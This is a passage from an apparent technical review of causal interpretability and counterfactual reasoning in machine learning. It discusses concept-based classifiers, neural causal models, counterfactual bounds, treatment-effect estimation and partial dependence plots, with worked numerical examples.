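The published paper's list for the classifier with all three inputs differs from this table. It includes the question that changes S and F and omits the one that changes S and C, but the theorem implies the reverse. When a question changes smiling and gender, the cheekbones may respond to the smile in an unknown way, but nothing unknown remains when the question sets both the smile and the cheekbones. A figure in the May 2025 version by Hwang and colleagues has the right five sets but assigns them to the classifier that uses only S and F.

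Developers may want a model to support several questions, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each question rules out certain inputs, leaving the intersection of the sets W_i ∪ ND(W_i). This intersection is the largest admissible set and contains every other. A developer who cares about smiling could therefore add age or hair colour to the face classifier, and the model could still answer the question. Applying the rule requires knowing the descendants of the concepts that the questions change, but not the rest of the causal graph.

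### The cost in accuracy

Adding a question can shrink the largest admissible set of inputs but never enlarge it, and adding an input has the same effect on the list of supported questions. Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between causal interpretability and predictive accuracy.

The face example illustrates the possible loss of accuracy. Suppose the true label is 1 for everyone who smiles or has high cheekbones. A classifier with access to both concepts can be right every time. For the 40% of people who do not smile, the best prediction from smiling and gender alone is 0. This is wrong for the 30% of them who have high cheekbones, so a classifier that uses only those two concepts is at most 88% accurate.

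The theorem is about sets of inputs, and whether leaving out an input lowers accuracy depends on the case. If the label depended only on smiling and gender, leaving out the cheekbones would not lower accuracy. Supporting another question does not always require leaving out more inputs. In the example, a classifier that already supports questions about smiling also supports questions about gender.

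To measure both sides of the trade-off, Hwang and colleagues built a dataset called BarMNIST from pictures of handwritten digits. It has 60,000 images with three yes-or-no concepts: whether the digit is 5 or higher (D), which of two colours it has (C), and whether there is a bar at the top (B). D affects B, and the two match in 90% of the images. D and C are correlated because they share a common cause. The label is 1 if there is a bar or if exactly one of D and C is 1. A random 10% of the labels are then flipped.

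They trained four models with different inputs. Accuracy was highest with all three concepts and lowest with the digit alone. The equations in the paper's appendix also imply a ceiling for each classifier, which no amount of training could raise:

| Inputs | Highest possible accuracy | Supports changing the digit | Supports changing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit, colour | 90% | no | yes |
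| Digit, colour | 85% | yes | yes |
| Bar, digit | about 73% | no | yes |
| Digit | 69% | yes | yes |

Hwang and colleagues had written the equations, so they could compare each estimated counterfactual with the true one. For questions that changed the colour, all four models gave correct estimates. For questions that changed the digit, the estimates were correct for the two classifiers that did not use the bar but had a large error for the most accurate classifier.

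Such an error can arise for an image with a bar, a digit of 5 or higher and C = 0. If the question is what the three-input classifier would have predicted had the digit been lower, applying the formula anyway would leave the bar in place and give a prediction of 1. But in at least 94% of such images, changing the digit would have removed the bar, and the classifier would have predicted 0.

In a second version of the dataset, the task was to predict the digit, and the bar affected the colour. A classifier that used only the bar gave correct answers about removing the bar, and one that also used the colour did not. These experiments confirm the theorem in a setting where the concept labels and the graph were correct by construction. The drop of about five percentage points from not using the bar is specific to these equations.

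The other experiment used CelebA, 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, including "attractive". Hwang and colleagues assumed that smiling affects whether the cheekbones look high and whether the mouth is open. They therefore used only smiling and gender as inputs, and asked whether each person would have been classified as attractive if they had smiled. Their model's score for attractiveness rose consistently across the photographs. Two comparison models, one that also took cheekbones as an input and one that also took both cheekbones and open mouth, often showed no increase.

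Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true answers for these photographs, so they appeal to the common-sense view that people generally look more attractive when they smile. This is weak support. They used a linear classifier, and if it gives smiling a single positive weight, a smile raises the score of every face, regardless of how the faces came about. Common sense about attractiveness also concerns human judgements, but the question was about the program's output. The paper shows edited photographs of the same people smiling, but these are only illustrations made with GPT-4o's image generator.

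### What the test takes for granted

Hwang and colleagues write on their conference poster that existing models "cannot answer their own counterfactual questions". That claim is too strong for questions about the model. In the balloon example, pasting an unsmiling mouth into the picture and running both classifiers again would show which one responded to the smile.

The proof for black-box models makes clear what is missing. It writes the answer as

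P(ŷ_w′, x) = Σ_x′ P(ŷ_x′) P(x′_w′, x).

The first factor is the program's output for an image x′, which one can obtain by running the program. The second is the probability of getting photograph x in reality and x′ if the concepts had been different, and access to the program does not help determine it. Suppose a classifier responds to narrowed eyes. With the same classifier and all the same photographs, its output for the man without the smile would have been 0 if smiling narrows the eyes, but 1 if the flash used at parties narrows them.

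Using an image editor to fill the gap introduces further assumptions. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) aims to measure how much the presence of a concept affects a classifier's output, rather than how closely the two are correlated. For example, because cars and bicycles often appear in the same pictures, many explanation methods wrongly give "car" as a reason for classifying a picture as "bicycle". The paper notes that there is often no easy way to add a concept to an image or remove it, and it uses a generative model to produce the altered images. The result therefore depends on what else that model changes. Removing a smile but leaving the cheeks raised, for instance, presupposes an answer to the question on which the two concept-based models differed.

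Concepts are harder to handle than pixels partly because of hidden common causes. According to *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, existing causal explanation methods assume that the features in the explanation share no unmeasured cause with the prediction, and this assumption fails for human-level features. The party is such a cause because it produces both the smile and the balloons that the classifier responds to.

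Agreement within a class also does not guarantee that the answer applies to anything beyond the classifier. A classifier that uses only gender passes the test for questions about smiling, because in every model in the class its prediction would have stayed the same if the person had not been smiling. That answer is correct for the classifier, but it gives no information about how anyone would have judged the unsmiling face.

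If the graph is wrong, the agreed answer can be wrong about the program. Suppose the developers overlook the effect of smiling on the cheekbones and accept the classifier that uses all three concepts. The formula leaves the man's cheekbones high and returns 1. It would return 1 after any number of retrainings, although the true answer is at most 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues present their requirement as mild because one needs to know only the descendants of the changed concepts, but even these can be contentious. They state that a model using smiling and gender can answer how the program would have classified a person "had they been a man". That holds only if gender does not affect smiling. If social expectations lead women to smile more in photographs, then smiling is a descendant of gender and the classifier fails the test for that question. We can't tell from the data which possibility is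 true, just as we couldn't tell from records of the two coins which one copied the other.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier's inputs are the true concepts, but in practice they are the extractor's estimates. Hwang and colleagues note that errors in these estimates carry over into the counterfactual answer. The errors can also be systematic, because the whole program, from pixels to estimated concepts to prediction, is a function of the pixels, like any black-box model. If an extractor estimates whether someone is smiling partly from the cheeks, the program would depend on the cheekbones even though "cheekbones" is not on its list of inputs. The program is concept-based only to the extent that the extractor's estimates depend on the concepts and nothing else.

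Finally, a good prediction sometimes depends on the excluded concepts. A radiologist recognises a tumour largely by its effects on the surrounding tissue. Suppose a program estimates a patient's prognosis from labelled features of a scan, and a doctor wants to know what it would have predicted if there had been no tumour. The program can answer this only if it uses none of the features that the tumour affects. It also can't use the raw image to recover the lost accuracy, because the pixels are descendants of all the concepts.

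### Other criteria

Some researchers define interpretability by what a user can do with a model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) calls a model interpretable for a given user if it satisfies four conditions. Each condition is a symmetry, meaning that something stays the same under a certain transformation.

- The user can predict the output. Translating the input into the user's own terms and applying a mental model gives the same result as running the program and translating its output.
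- The model reduces its input to the information that matters for the task. Otherwise nobody could check the first condition, since even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values.
- The model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's words. "Noir" is a sound translation of "black" because both pick out the same things.
- The model has a form with which the user can reason. Someone who thinks only in weighted sums cannot follow an "exclusive or", while someone who also uses piecewise-linear functions can.

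*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a later proposal based on symmetries, also starts from the user, whose reasoning capacity it treats as limited.

Barbiero and colleagues say that an interpretable model supports counterfactuals, which they compute by abduction, action and prediction. This procedure gives one answer for each fully specified model. It gives 0.3 for one of the two concept-based face models and 0.5 for the other. A user who understands "smiling or high cheekbones" might find both models easy to follow. None of the four conditions requires the two models to give the same answer.

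A class can also pass the test of Hwang and colleagues with models that Barbiero and colleagues would reject. The BarMNIST classifiers were small three-layer neural networks. Barbiero and colleagues exclude such networks, even when their inputs are concepts, because they can compute almost any function and so have no structure that a user could rely on. The classifier using digit and colour still supported every question in the experiment. Whether a user can anticipate a program's output is therefore separate from whether a counterfactual question has a well-determined answer, and a bank that must justify its loan decisions may need both.

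*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about research on the internals of language models, takes a position closer to that of Hwang and colleagues. It asks researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions it involves, and the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The evidence identifies the quantity only if the quantity has the same value under every hypothesis in that set.

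They see the symmetry account as complementary to their own but object that it leaves unclear how breaking a symmetry leads to a practical failure. They also object that it may cause a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the structures people understand and miss others that influence a model's behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues also address a problem that Hwang and colleagues avoid by assuming labelled concepts. Without labels, a method that looks for concepts inside a network can often mix its coordinates in any reversible way and fit the data equally well. One solution may have separate coordinates for speech and music, and another may blend the two. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. How much this matters depends on the task, since some mixing that is harmless for sorting texts into two categories would spoil an attempt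 to edit a single piece of knowledge. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a graded standard, while the definition of Hwang and colleagues allows only a pass or a fail for each question.

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, 2025) still follows the older, looser usage. It describes concept-based models with a built-in causal graph and credits them with better "causal interpretability" because they support the analysis of interventions and counterfactuals. Under the stricter definition, a graph is not enough, because the two concept-based face models have the same graph, with an arrow from smiling to cheekbones, but give different answers about the man in the photograph.

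## Models built to answer causal questions

Models meant to answer causal questions still usually start from a causal graph, because the graph can be enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Answering what would have happened in a particular case usually requires a further assumption about the equations relating the variables, and the model's answer is no more reliable than that assumption.

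### Neural causal models

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that observational data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. Xia and colleagues therefore supply a causal graph along with the data. Their neural causal model has one neural network for each variable in the graph. Each network takes as inputs the variable's parents and random numbers that represent background factors. If the graph allows two variables to have a hidden common cause, their networks share one of these random numbers.

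To estimate the effect of setting X to 1, the user replaces X's network with the constant 1 and runs the others many times. The result is correct if the graph is right, the model reproduces the data and the effect is identifiable. Xia and colleagues test the last condition by training two copies of the model:

1. Both copies use the same graph and learn to reproduce the same data.
2. The training objective also favours a high value of the effect in one copy and a low value in the other.
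3. The weight of this extra term falls during training, from 1 to 0.001 in their experiments, so that fitting the data comes to dominate.
4. If the two copies end up with nearly the same effect, the effect counts as identifiable and either copy gives the estimate. "Nearly" means within a threshold, such as 0.03.

For the two coins, both copies should estimate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) as 0.9 if the graph has only an arrow from X to Y, and as 0.5 if it has only an arrow from Y to X. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and also allows a hidden common cause, one copy should reach the lower limit of 0.45 and the other the upper limit of 0.95.

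Xia and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and perfect training, the two copies of their model agree exactly when all structural causal models with that graph and those data agree. Under those conditions, the copies cannot agree just because neither is flexible enough to represent the alternative.

They tried the procedure on eight simulated systems, giving it the correct graph each time. The effect was identifiable in four of them, including one with the same structure as the smoking, tar and cancer example. In those four, the gap between the copies shrank slowly towards zero over 3,000 rounds of training. In the other four, it grew quickly and stayed large. Stopping too early would therefore tend to make an answerable question look unanswerable, which is safer than making an unanswerable question look answerable.

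Xia and colleagues also trained an ordinary generative model that used P(y | x) in place of P(y | do(x)). It fitted the data better as the sample grew, but its estimate of the effect was correct only in the one system where the two quantities are equal.

Someone has to supply the graph, and learning it from the same data is unreliable. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes a method in which neural networks that represent different graphs compete to imitate the data. In 100 runs on one dataset, the method found one true arrow 54 times, reversed it 35 times, and included a particular false arrow 95 times. A neural causal model with a false arrow can still reproduce the data, and its two copies can agree on a wrong effect.

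### Ranks

This version of the neural causal model estimates the effects of interventions. Even a correct causal graph and a perfect experiment may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question.

Suppose a large randomised trial measures a health score. The scores follow a bell curve in each group, with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 with treatment, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 without it. A treated participant scored 12. What would this person have scored without treatment?

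Let U be a background factor that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two models fit the trial:

| | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-preserving | Y = 10 + 2U | Y = 6 + U |
| Rank-reversing | Y = 10 + 2U | Y = 6 − U |

In both models, the participant's score of 12 equals 10 + 2U, so abduction gives U = 1. Without treatment, the participant would have scored 6 + U = 7 in the first model and 6 − U = 5 in the second. People who do well with treatment would also have done well without it in the first model, but would have done badly in the second. Since U is equally likely to be 1 or −1, 6 + U and 6 − U have the same distribution, so no experiment that assigns the treatment and records the score can distinguish the models.

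The difference also matters to anyone deciding whether to give the treatment. The average effect is 4 points in both models, but the effect on a given person is 4 + U in the first and 4 + 3U in the second. So the treatment lowers the scores of about 3 people in 100,000 in the first model and about 9% of people in the second.

Models that give a single answer to such questions must exclude one of these possibilities. Some require each equation to be invertible, so that a person's outcome and its recorded causes determine the background factor. Invertibility is not enough to exclude either possibility here, because both models are invertible. Requiring the score to rise with U both with and without treatment is enough. This assumption is called rank preservation.

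A stronger assumption is additive noise, Y = f(T) + U, where T is the treatment. Under this assumption, the treatment shifts everyone's score by the same amount, unless other recorded variables change the effect. The trial data contradict this, because a constant shift would leave the standard deviation unchanged. If both standard deviations had been 2, additive noise would have fitted the data and given an answer of 8, but a rank-reversing model would also have fitted them and given an answer of 4.

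### Bounds on counterfactuals

Someone who does not want to assume anything about ranks can report every answer that fits the data. Suppose that 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% recover without it. There are four types of patient, and the trial limits how common each can be:

| Patients who recover | Share if the treatment helps as few as possible | Share if it helps as many as possible |
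|---|---|---|
| only with treatment | 30% | 60% |
| with or without treatment | 40% | 10% |
| only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| in neither case | 30% | 0% |

The first two rows must add up to 70% and the middle two to 40%. The share who recover either way can't exceed 40%, and it can't be below 10%, because 70% and 40% add up to 110%. Subtracting this share from 70% gives the share who benefit, which is therefore between 30% and 60%. For a treated patient who recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without the treatment is between 30/70, or 43%, and 60/70, or 86%.

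Rank preservation corresponds to the middle column, where the treatment harms nobody. More detailed trial data can refute it. Suppose that half of the patients are men, of whom 90% recover with treatment and 10% without, while 50% of women recover with treatment and 70% without. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%, but the treatment must harm at least 20% of the women, which is 10% of all patients. The share of all patients who benefit is now between 40% and 60%. The overall rates could not confirm rank preservation, however, because they are also compatible with a treatment that harms 30% of patients.

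*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) defines such bounds in general as the lowest and highest answers among all structural causal models that match the data and satisfy the stated assumptions. For variables with finitely many values, the search can be made exact by listing every way each variable could respond to its parents, as the table does for recovery, and treating the share of each response type as an unknown.

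In the simplest cases this gives a linear program, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software can find the exact limits, whereas a pair of trained networks may fail to reach them and make the range look too narrow. Bellot shows how to tell from the graph and the question whether one linear program is enough, provided no connected group of confounded variables has more than two hidden causes.

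The number of response types grows very fast with the number of parents. A yes-or-no variable has four response types with one yes-or-no parent, 16 with two and more than four billion with five.

Bellot's software also shows how an assumption affects the answer. In an example about job training, the user specifies that training comes before employment and never leaves anyone unemployed who would otherwise have a job. The share of people who would be employed if everyone received training is then between 0.557 and 0.857. Even a range that wide may be useful if, for instance, the programme is worthwhile at any employment rate above 50%, because every value in the range then supports the same decision.

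### Causal models of concepts

A graph over concepts, such as the one built into Dominici's concept models, leaves the same choice between assuming particular equations and reporting a range. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does both. Its method explains an existing classifier, which may read raw pixels, by combining it with a structural causal model of the concepts and an image generator. The generator turns a set of concept values, plus everything else about a photograph, into a new photograph.

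They applied the method to classifiers of celebrity photographs. In one example, the classifier judged a woman to be young, and the question was how likely it would have been to judge her old if she had been old. The generator made four aged versions of the picture: one with grey hair, one with glasses, one with both and one with neither. The classifier still judged the last of these to be young and the other three to be old. The answer is therefore the probability that this woman would have had grey hair or glasses if she had been old, and it depends on the causal model:

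| Treatment of hair and glasses | Probability that the classifier would judge her old |
|---|---|
| Age does not affect them | 0 |
| One chosen set of equations | 0.121 |
| All equations that fit the graph and the data | 0.121 to 0.138 |

Treating the concepts as independent gives the wrong answer because it leaves the woman's hair and glasses unchanged. The last row shows that the choice of equations hardly matters for this photograph. The narrow range takes the graph and the image generator as given, so it is not a margin of error for the whole method.

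Both are open to question. A structure-learning program built the graph from correlations in the data, and a language model set the directions of the arrows. Age and gender are correlated in the photographs, but Bjøru and colleagues made them independent in the graph because they attributed the correlation to how the dataset was collected. They also kept an arrow from gender to smiling as shorthand for social expectations.

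The generator has to change the chosen concepts and nothing else. In theory, this requires everything else in the picture to be independent of those concepts. Balloons at a party where everyone smiles would break this requirement, because they are associated with smiling. In practice, the program passes the whole original photograph to the generator, which Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge violates their assumption. They checked the results by looking at the pictures.

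The generator also represents only two ages, young and old. If it redraws someone on the borderline who is supposed to stay young, it may make that person look younger. The method could then attribute a change in the classifier's output to new glasses when the accidental change in age caused it. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, adding grey hair changed the label for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. Part of this effect may come from the poorer quality of the generated pictures with grey hair.

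Biologists use a related design to ask what a particular cell would have looked like after a drug. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from measurements of how active each gene is in single cells. Labels record concepts such as the cell's type, the drug it received or the activity of a biological pathway. One network splits a cell's measurements into estimated concepts and a remainder, and a second network reconstructs the measurements from both. To edit a cell, the program computes its remainder, changes a concept and runs the second network again. These steps correspond to abduction, action and prediction.

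Andersson and colleagues assume that the background factors in the remainder are independent of the concepts, and they penalize correlation between the two in the training objective. Independence alone does not determine the edited cell. In the health-score trial, U is independent of the treatment in both models, yet one gives 7 and the other 5. Something else, such as the form of the program's networks, has to determine which answer it gives. Editing one concept also leaves the others unchanged, so a user who changes the drug has to work out whether the drug would have changed the pathway too.

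### Readable models of treatment effects

Doctors choosing a treatment may need an estimate of its effect on patients like theirs, in a form they can inspect. Kim and Bastani (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees*, produce such estimates in three steps. First, they train a neural network to predict outcomes from a person's characteristics and treatment, while making the treated and untreated groups look alike in its internal representation. Next, they use the network to predict the outcome with and without treatment for every person in the records. Finally, they fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to these predictions. The estimated effect is the difference between the readable model's predictions for the same person with and without treatment.

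Kim and Bastani call this quantity the individual treatment effect, but they define it as the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics. A question about this average is a question about interventions, so the problem with ranks does not arise. In the health-score trial, the average effect is 4 whichever model is true.

The method makes two assumptions. The recorded characteristics must include every confounder of treatment and outcome, and people with any given set of characteristics must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Under these assumptions, Kim and Bastani prove a bound on E, the average squared error of the estimated effects:

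E ≤ 8I + 4(L₁ + L₀ + D − 2σ²)

Here, I is the average squared difference between the readable model's predictions and the network's. L₁ and L₀ are the network's squared prediction errors for treated and untreated people, and D measures how much the two groups still differ in the network's internal representation. The last term, σ², is the variation in outcomes that no model could predict from the recorded characteristics. Simplifying the tree to make it more readable may raise I, so the formula accounts for the possible loss of accuracy.

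The guarantee fails if a confounder is missing, and the formula gives no sign of this. In the drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of the others, although the drug lowers survival from 40% to 25% overall. If the records contain only the drug and the outcome, a readable model will estimate the effect as +0.42, while the true effect is −0.15. The model can match the network exactly, and the two groups look identical because the records contain no other information about the patients. The bound on the squared error calculated from these records is at most about 0.1, but the actual squared error is 0.57², or about 0.32.

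Kim and Bastani tested the method on records of 747 children and their mothers, using simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. The typical error (the square root of E) was 0.93 for the neural network, 3.67 for a six-level decision tree that imitated the network, and 4.31 for a similar tree trained directly on the records. Imitation made the tree more accurate, but choosing this readable model over the network still meant about four times the error.

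### Predictors trained on simulated causal models

Since 2025, researchers have also trained networks on thousands of artificial causal problems and then applied the networks to new data without further training. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for counterfactuals. The user supplies a table of past records, one person's complete record and a new value for the treatment, but does not need to supply a causal graph. The program returns a probability distribution for the outcome this person would have had under that treatment.

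The model's assumptions are built into its training problems. For each problem, a simulator draws a random causal graph and random equations with additive noise, and records every variable. It generates each case twice, first as it happened and then with a different treatment but the same background factors. The network learns to predict the outcome in the second version from the first version and a table of other cases. Under these conditions, the data and the graph together determine the counterfactual outcome for each case, so with enough data only the graph remains uncertain.

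Han and colleagues illustrate that uncertainty with a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X. All three follow a standard bell curve, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The variables could have arisen in any of six orders, with each one depending on those before it, and all six produce the same data. Suppose that T had been one unit higher for some person:

| Order of the variables | Change in that person's Y | Weight |
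|---|---|---|
| Y before T (three orders) | none | 1/2 |
| T first (two orders) | + 1/2 | 1/3 |
| X, then T, then Y | + 1/3 | 1/6 |

The ideal answer is this weighted mixture, and the program comes closer to it with more records. The typical error in the mean of its predicted distribution was 0.46 with 50 records and 0.09 with 1,000. The program reports three possible outcomes, which is an advantage over a method that picks one graph and would report only one.

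The weights, however, come from the simulator, which treats all six orders as equally likely. More data would not change them. A user who knows that the treatment came before the outcome could discard the first row and double the other weights, but can't enter this knowledge through any of the program's three inputs. The mixture also leaves out models without additive noise, such as the rank-reversing one. A narrow prediction means that the plausible models in the simulator's family agree.

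Han and colleagues compared the program with seven others on seven simulated datasets that satisfied its assumptions. The program had the lowest error on six. Some problems remained hard. On one, its typical error was 1.20, compared with 1.37 for predicting that nothing would change. In principle, the right answer could be worked out from this kind of data, but 2,000 records were not enough to find it.

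The program also did well on a simulated production line whose 104 unrecorded variables and non-additive noise violated its assumptions. It had to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. At one setting, the program was right for 98% of the parts, compared with 93% for predicting no change. At a higher force, the program and one of the older methods were both right every time.

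Stumpf and Quinzan (2026), in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, present a program that also works without being given a graph. On seven simulated test problems, its competitors had 1.6 to 7 times as much squared error, even though they received the true graph or the order of its variables. But for this comparison, Stumpf and Quinzan trained all the programs on pairs of actual and counterfactual outcomes from the same system they were testing, and nobody has such pairs for real patients. In a more realistic test, they trained the program only on other, randomly generated systems, and it still did better than competitors that had to estimate the graph.

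Stumpf and Quinzan also define counterfactuals differently. In the account used so far, "if ice cream sales had been lower" means that someone closes the shops and the weather stays hot. They use "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave the equations alone and change the background factors. Sales would have been lower because the day was cooler, and there would have been less violent crime as well. Both readings are reasonable, but a mayor who wants to know what closing the shops would do needs the first.

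### What tests can reach

Most of the numbers above come from simulations, because a simulator can replay the same case with a different treatment. Simulations can show that a program finds the right answer when its assumptions hold, and how badly it fails when they don't, but not whether the assumptions hold in a particular hospital. This limit applies even to realistic simulations. Han and colleagues used a model fitted to vineyard experiments in Tuscany to estimate how a different harvest time would have changed a batch of grapes. Their program's predictions of sugar content were off by 2%, but the "true" values used to calculate that error came from the fitted model.

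Randomised trials can test claims about the real world if the claims are about groups. Kim and Bastani used job-training data that included a trial with 722 people. Each of their models recommends training for some people and not for others. To estimate how well people would do if everyone followed a model's recommendations, they looked at the trial participants whose random assignment happened to match those recommendations. This estimate does not require knowing the effect of training on any single participant.

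The results were less favourable than in the simulation. About 24% of people would have been without a job under the recommendations of a decision tree that imitated the neural network, compared with 27% to 29% under those of ordinary trees trained directly on the records. A different kind of tree, designed to estimate treatment effects and trained without the network, did best, at just under 22%. The network itself reached 23.5%, and a model that imitates it is unlikely to do better.

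Such tests cannot check individual counterfactuals. Measuring a cell's gene activity in this way destroys the cell, so Andersson and colleagues could compare edited cells with true counterfactuals only in synthetic data. With real cells, they compared populations. A rank-reversing program could get a perfect score on that comparison, because it predicts every population correctly.

Stumpf and Quinzan used classifiers to check whether an edited chest X-ray showed the intended age, sex or disease. This tests whether the edit is visible, but not whether the patient's X-ray would have looked like that. The program did poorly even by this measure on features absent from its training.

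Treating the same patient in one month and not in the next gets around the problem only if nothing else about the patient changes in between and the first month's treatment has no lasting effect. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a chronic headache, but the approach is useless for surgery or for a patient who has died.

Researchers can look for the background factors themselves. If a blood test turned out to measure U in the trial with the health scores, they could check whether untreated people with high values had higher scores than untreated people with low values. This comparison would let them answer part of a counterfactual question from observed data.

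### Counterfactuals in a world with chance

Pearl assumes that a complete description of the background factors U would fix every outcome, so that chance only reflects what the modeller does not know. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that such factors need not exist, and that counterfactuals are meaningless where they don't. Beckers (2025) takes a position between the two in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, arguing that even simple settings can produce probabilistic models that no realistic extra variables would make deterministic, but that counterfactuals in such models still have definite probabilities.

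His account applies to causally complete models, which include every cause of each variable they explain. If such a model still gives only probabilities, the outcomes with and without treatment are independent given the causes in the model.

This gives a third answer for the participant who scored 12. If the treatment is the only cause of the score and the rest is chance, this person's score without treatment would have had the same distribution as anyone else's, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The range for the share of patients who benefit also shrinks to a single number. If recovery has a 70% chance with treatment and, independently, a 40% chance without it, the share who would recover only with treatment is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

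The two accounts can disagree sharply, as the eye disease example shows. Under the original equation, a treated patient who went blind must have had a rare condition, and so would have recovered without treatment. Beckers accepts that answer if the condition is real, since he agrees with Pearl about deterministic models with realistic variables. But the trial results would be the same if there were no such condition and 1% of treated patients went blind by pure chance, and in that case this patient would have had a 99% chance of going blind without treatment.

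Completeness is therefore as much an assumption as rank preservation. Researchers can refute it by finding another cause, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Few medical models could be called complete, and Beckers acknowledges that this limits the practical use of his account. The best candidates for a complete model are systems that people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, including AI systems.

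## What effect plots and feature scores measure

Developers build most predictive models only to predict, so analysts usually explain them afterwards, by running them on altered inputs and averaging the outputs. An effect plot shows how the average output varies with one input. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Both require the analyst to choose how to handle the other inputs, and the meaning of the plot or score depends on that choice.

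### Partial dependence plots

Suppose a bank wants to see how its loan program responds to income. An analyst takes the forms of past applicants, writes €30,000 in every income field, leaves the other fields alone, runs the program on all the altered forms and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other incomes and joining the points gives a partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. If f is the program, x_S is the value of the input under study and X_C stands for the other inputs, the height of the curve is

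PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)],

where the average runs over the other inputs as they occur in the whole population. Analysts often draw a separate curve for each applicant too, to see whether the program responds to income in the same way for everyone.

Averaging the outputs over only the applicants who actually earn €30,000 would give a different quantity, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Those applicants also differ from the others in age, savings and much else, and the average would include the effects of those differences on the output.

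Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that Friedman's formula is the same as back-door adjustment. A well-trained program approximates the average outcome for given inputs, and the plot averages this over the distribution of the inputs not being plotted. In the example of the 700 patients, if a program returned the recovery rate for each combination of drug and gender, its partial dependence on the drug would equal the adjusted recovery rates.

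The plot therefore shows a real effect if the program is accurate, its other inputs meet the back-door criterion, and the program does not have to extrapolate because the records cover the combinations that the average uses. Developers choose inputs for their predictive value, so the inputs may not meet these conditions.

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on data from 506 districts around Boston. They trained three kinds of model to predict house prices from air pollution and other features, such as crime and distance from the city's employment centres. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block all the back-door paths. The curves suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides below about 0.67 parts per 10 million and drop above that level. An unrecorded confounder could also produce this drop, so Zhao and Hastie do not conclude that pollution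 causes it and recommend treating such a curve as a hypothesis for a more careful study.

The criterion's ban on descendants of the input under study is easy to violate. In the earlier coffee example, each cup raises a heart-risk score by 1 directly and by 6 through blood pressure. If a program receives both coffee and blood pressure, its partial dependence on coffee rises by only 1 per cup. If coffee acted only through blood pressure, a program with the blood pressure reading could be accurate without using coffee. Its plot for coffee would then be flat, although each cup would still raise the risk score by 6.

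### Total and direct effects

The flat curve is a correct answer to a different question. The total effect of changing X is the change in the expected outcome when someone sets X to a new value and everything downstream responds. A direct effect excludes how the mediators, the variables through which X acts, respond. A controlled direct effect holds the mediators at the same chosen values for everyone, while a natural direct effect holds them at the values they would have had if X had not changed. In the coffee example, both direct effects are 1.

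Total and direct effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston data, house prices rise with distance from the employment centres. But Zhao and Hastie's curves for individual districts, which hold the other features fixed, show prices falling with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people would pay more to live near the city if the area did not also have more crime and other drawbacks.

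*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) proves that a partial dependence plot always shows a natural direct effect on the model's output. To measure this effect for income, one changes an applicant's income and resets everything that income affects to its recorded value. The model then receives the original form with only the income field changed, which is the same input that the plot uses. The result requires no causal graph, but it applies to the model's output, not to the real outcome.

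Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, uses "natural direct effect" in a second sense, matching it to a different graph, the accumulated local effects plot. This plot averages the change in output only over cases that start at or near the value being changed. Suppose a program multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the partial dependence from 0 to 1/2, because x₂ is 1 in half of all cases. The accumulated local effects plot shows no change, because it uses only the cases with x₁ = 0, where x₂ is also 0. If a program contains interactions like this one, a reader needs to know which average the analyst used.

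Loftus and colleagues show total effects by using a structural causal model of the inputs instead of assuming that the other inputs stay fixed. For each record and each new value of the input under study, the analyst works out how the inputs it affects, directly or indirectly, would have changed, then runs the machine-learning model on the altered record. The average of the resulting curves is a total dependence plot, one of several "causal dependence plots" this method can produce.

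Their main example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise.

When P rises from 0.5 to 1, average funding rises from 0.25 to 2 and average salary from 0 to 1, so the total effect is +1. With funding held fixed, the salary falls by 0.75. The indirect effect, through funding, is +1.75.

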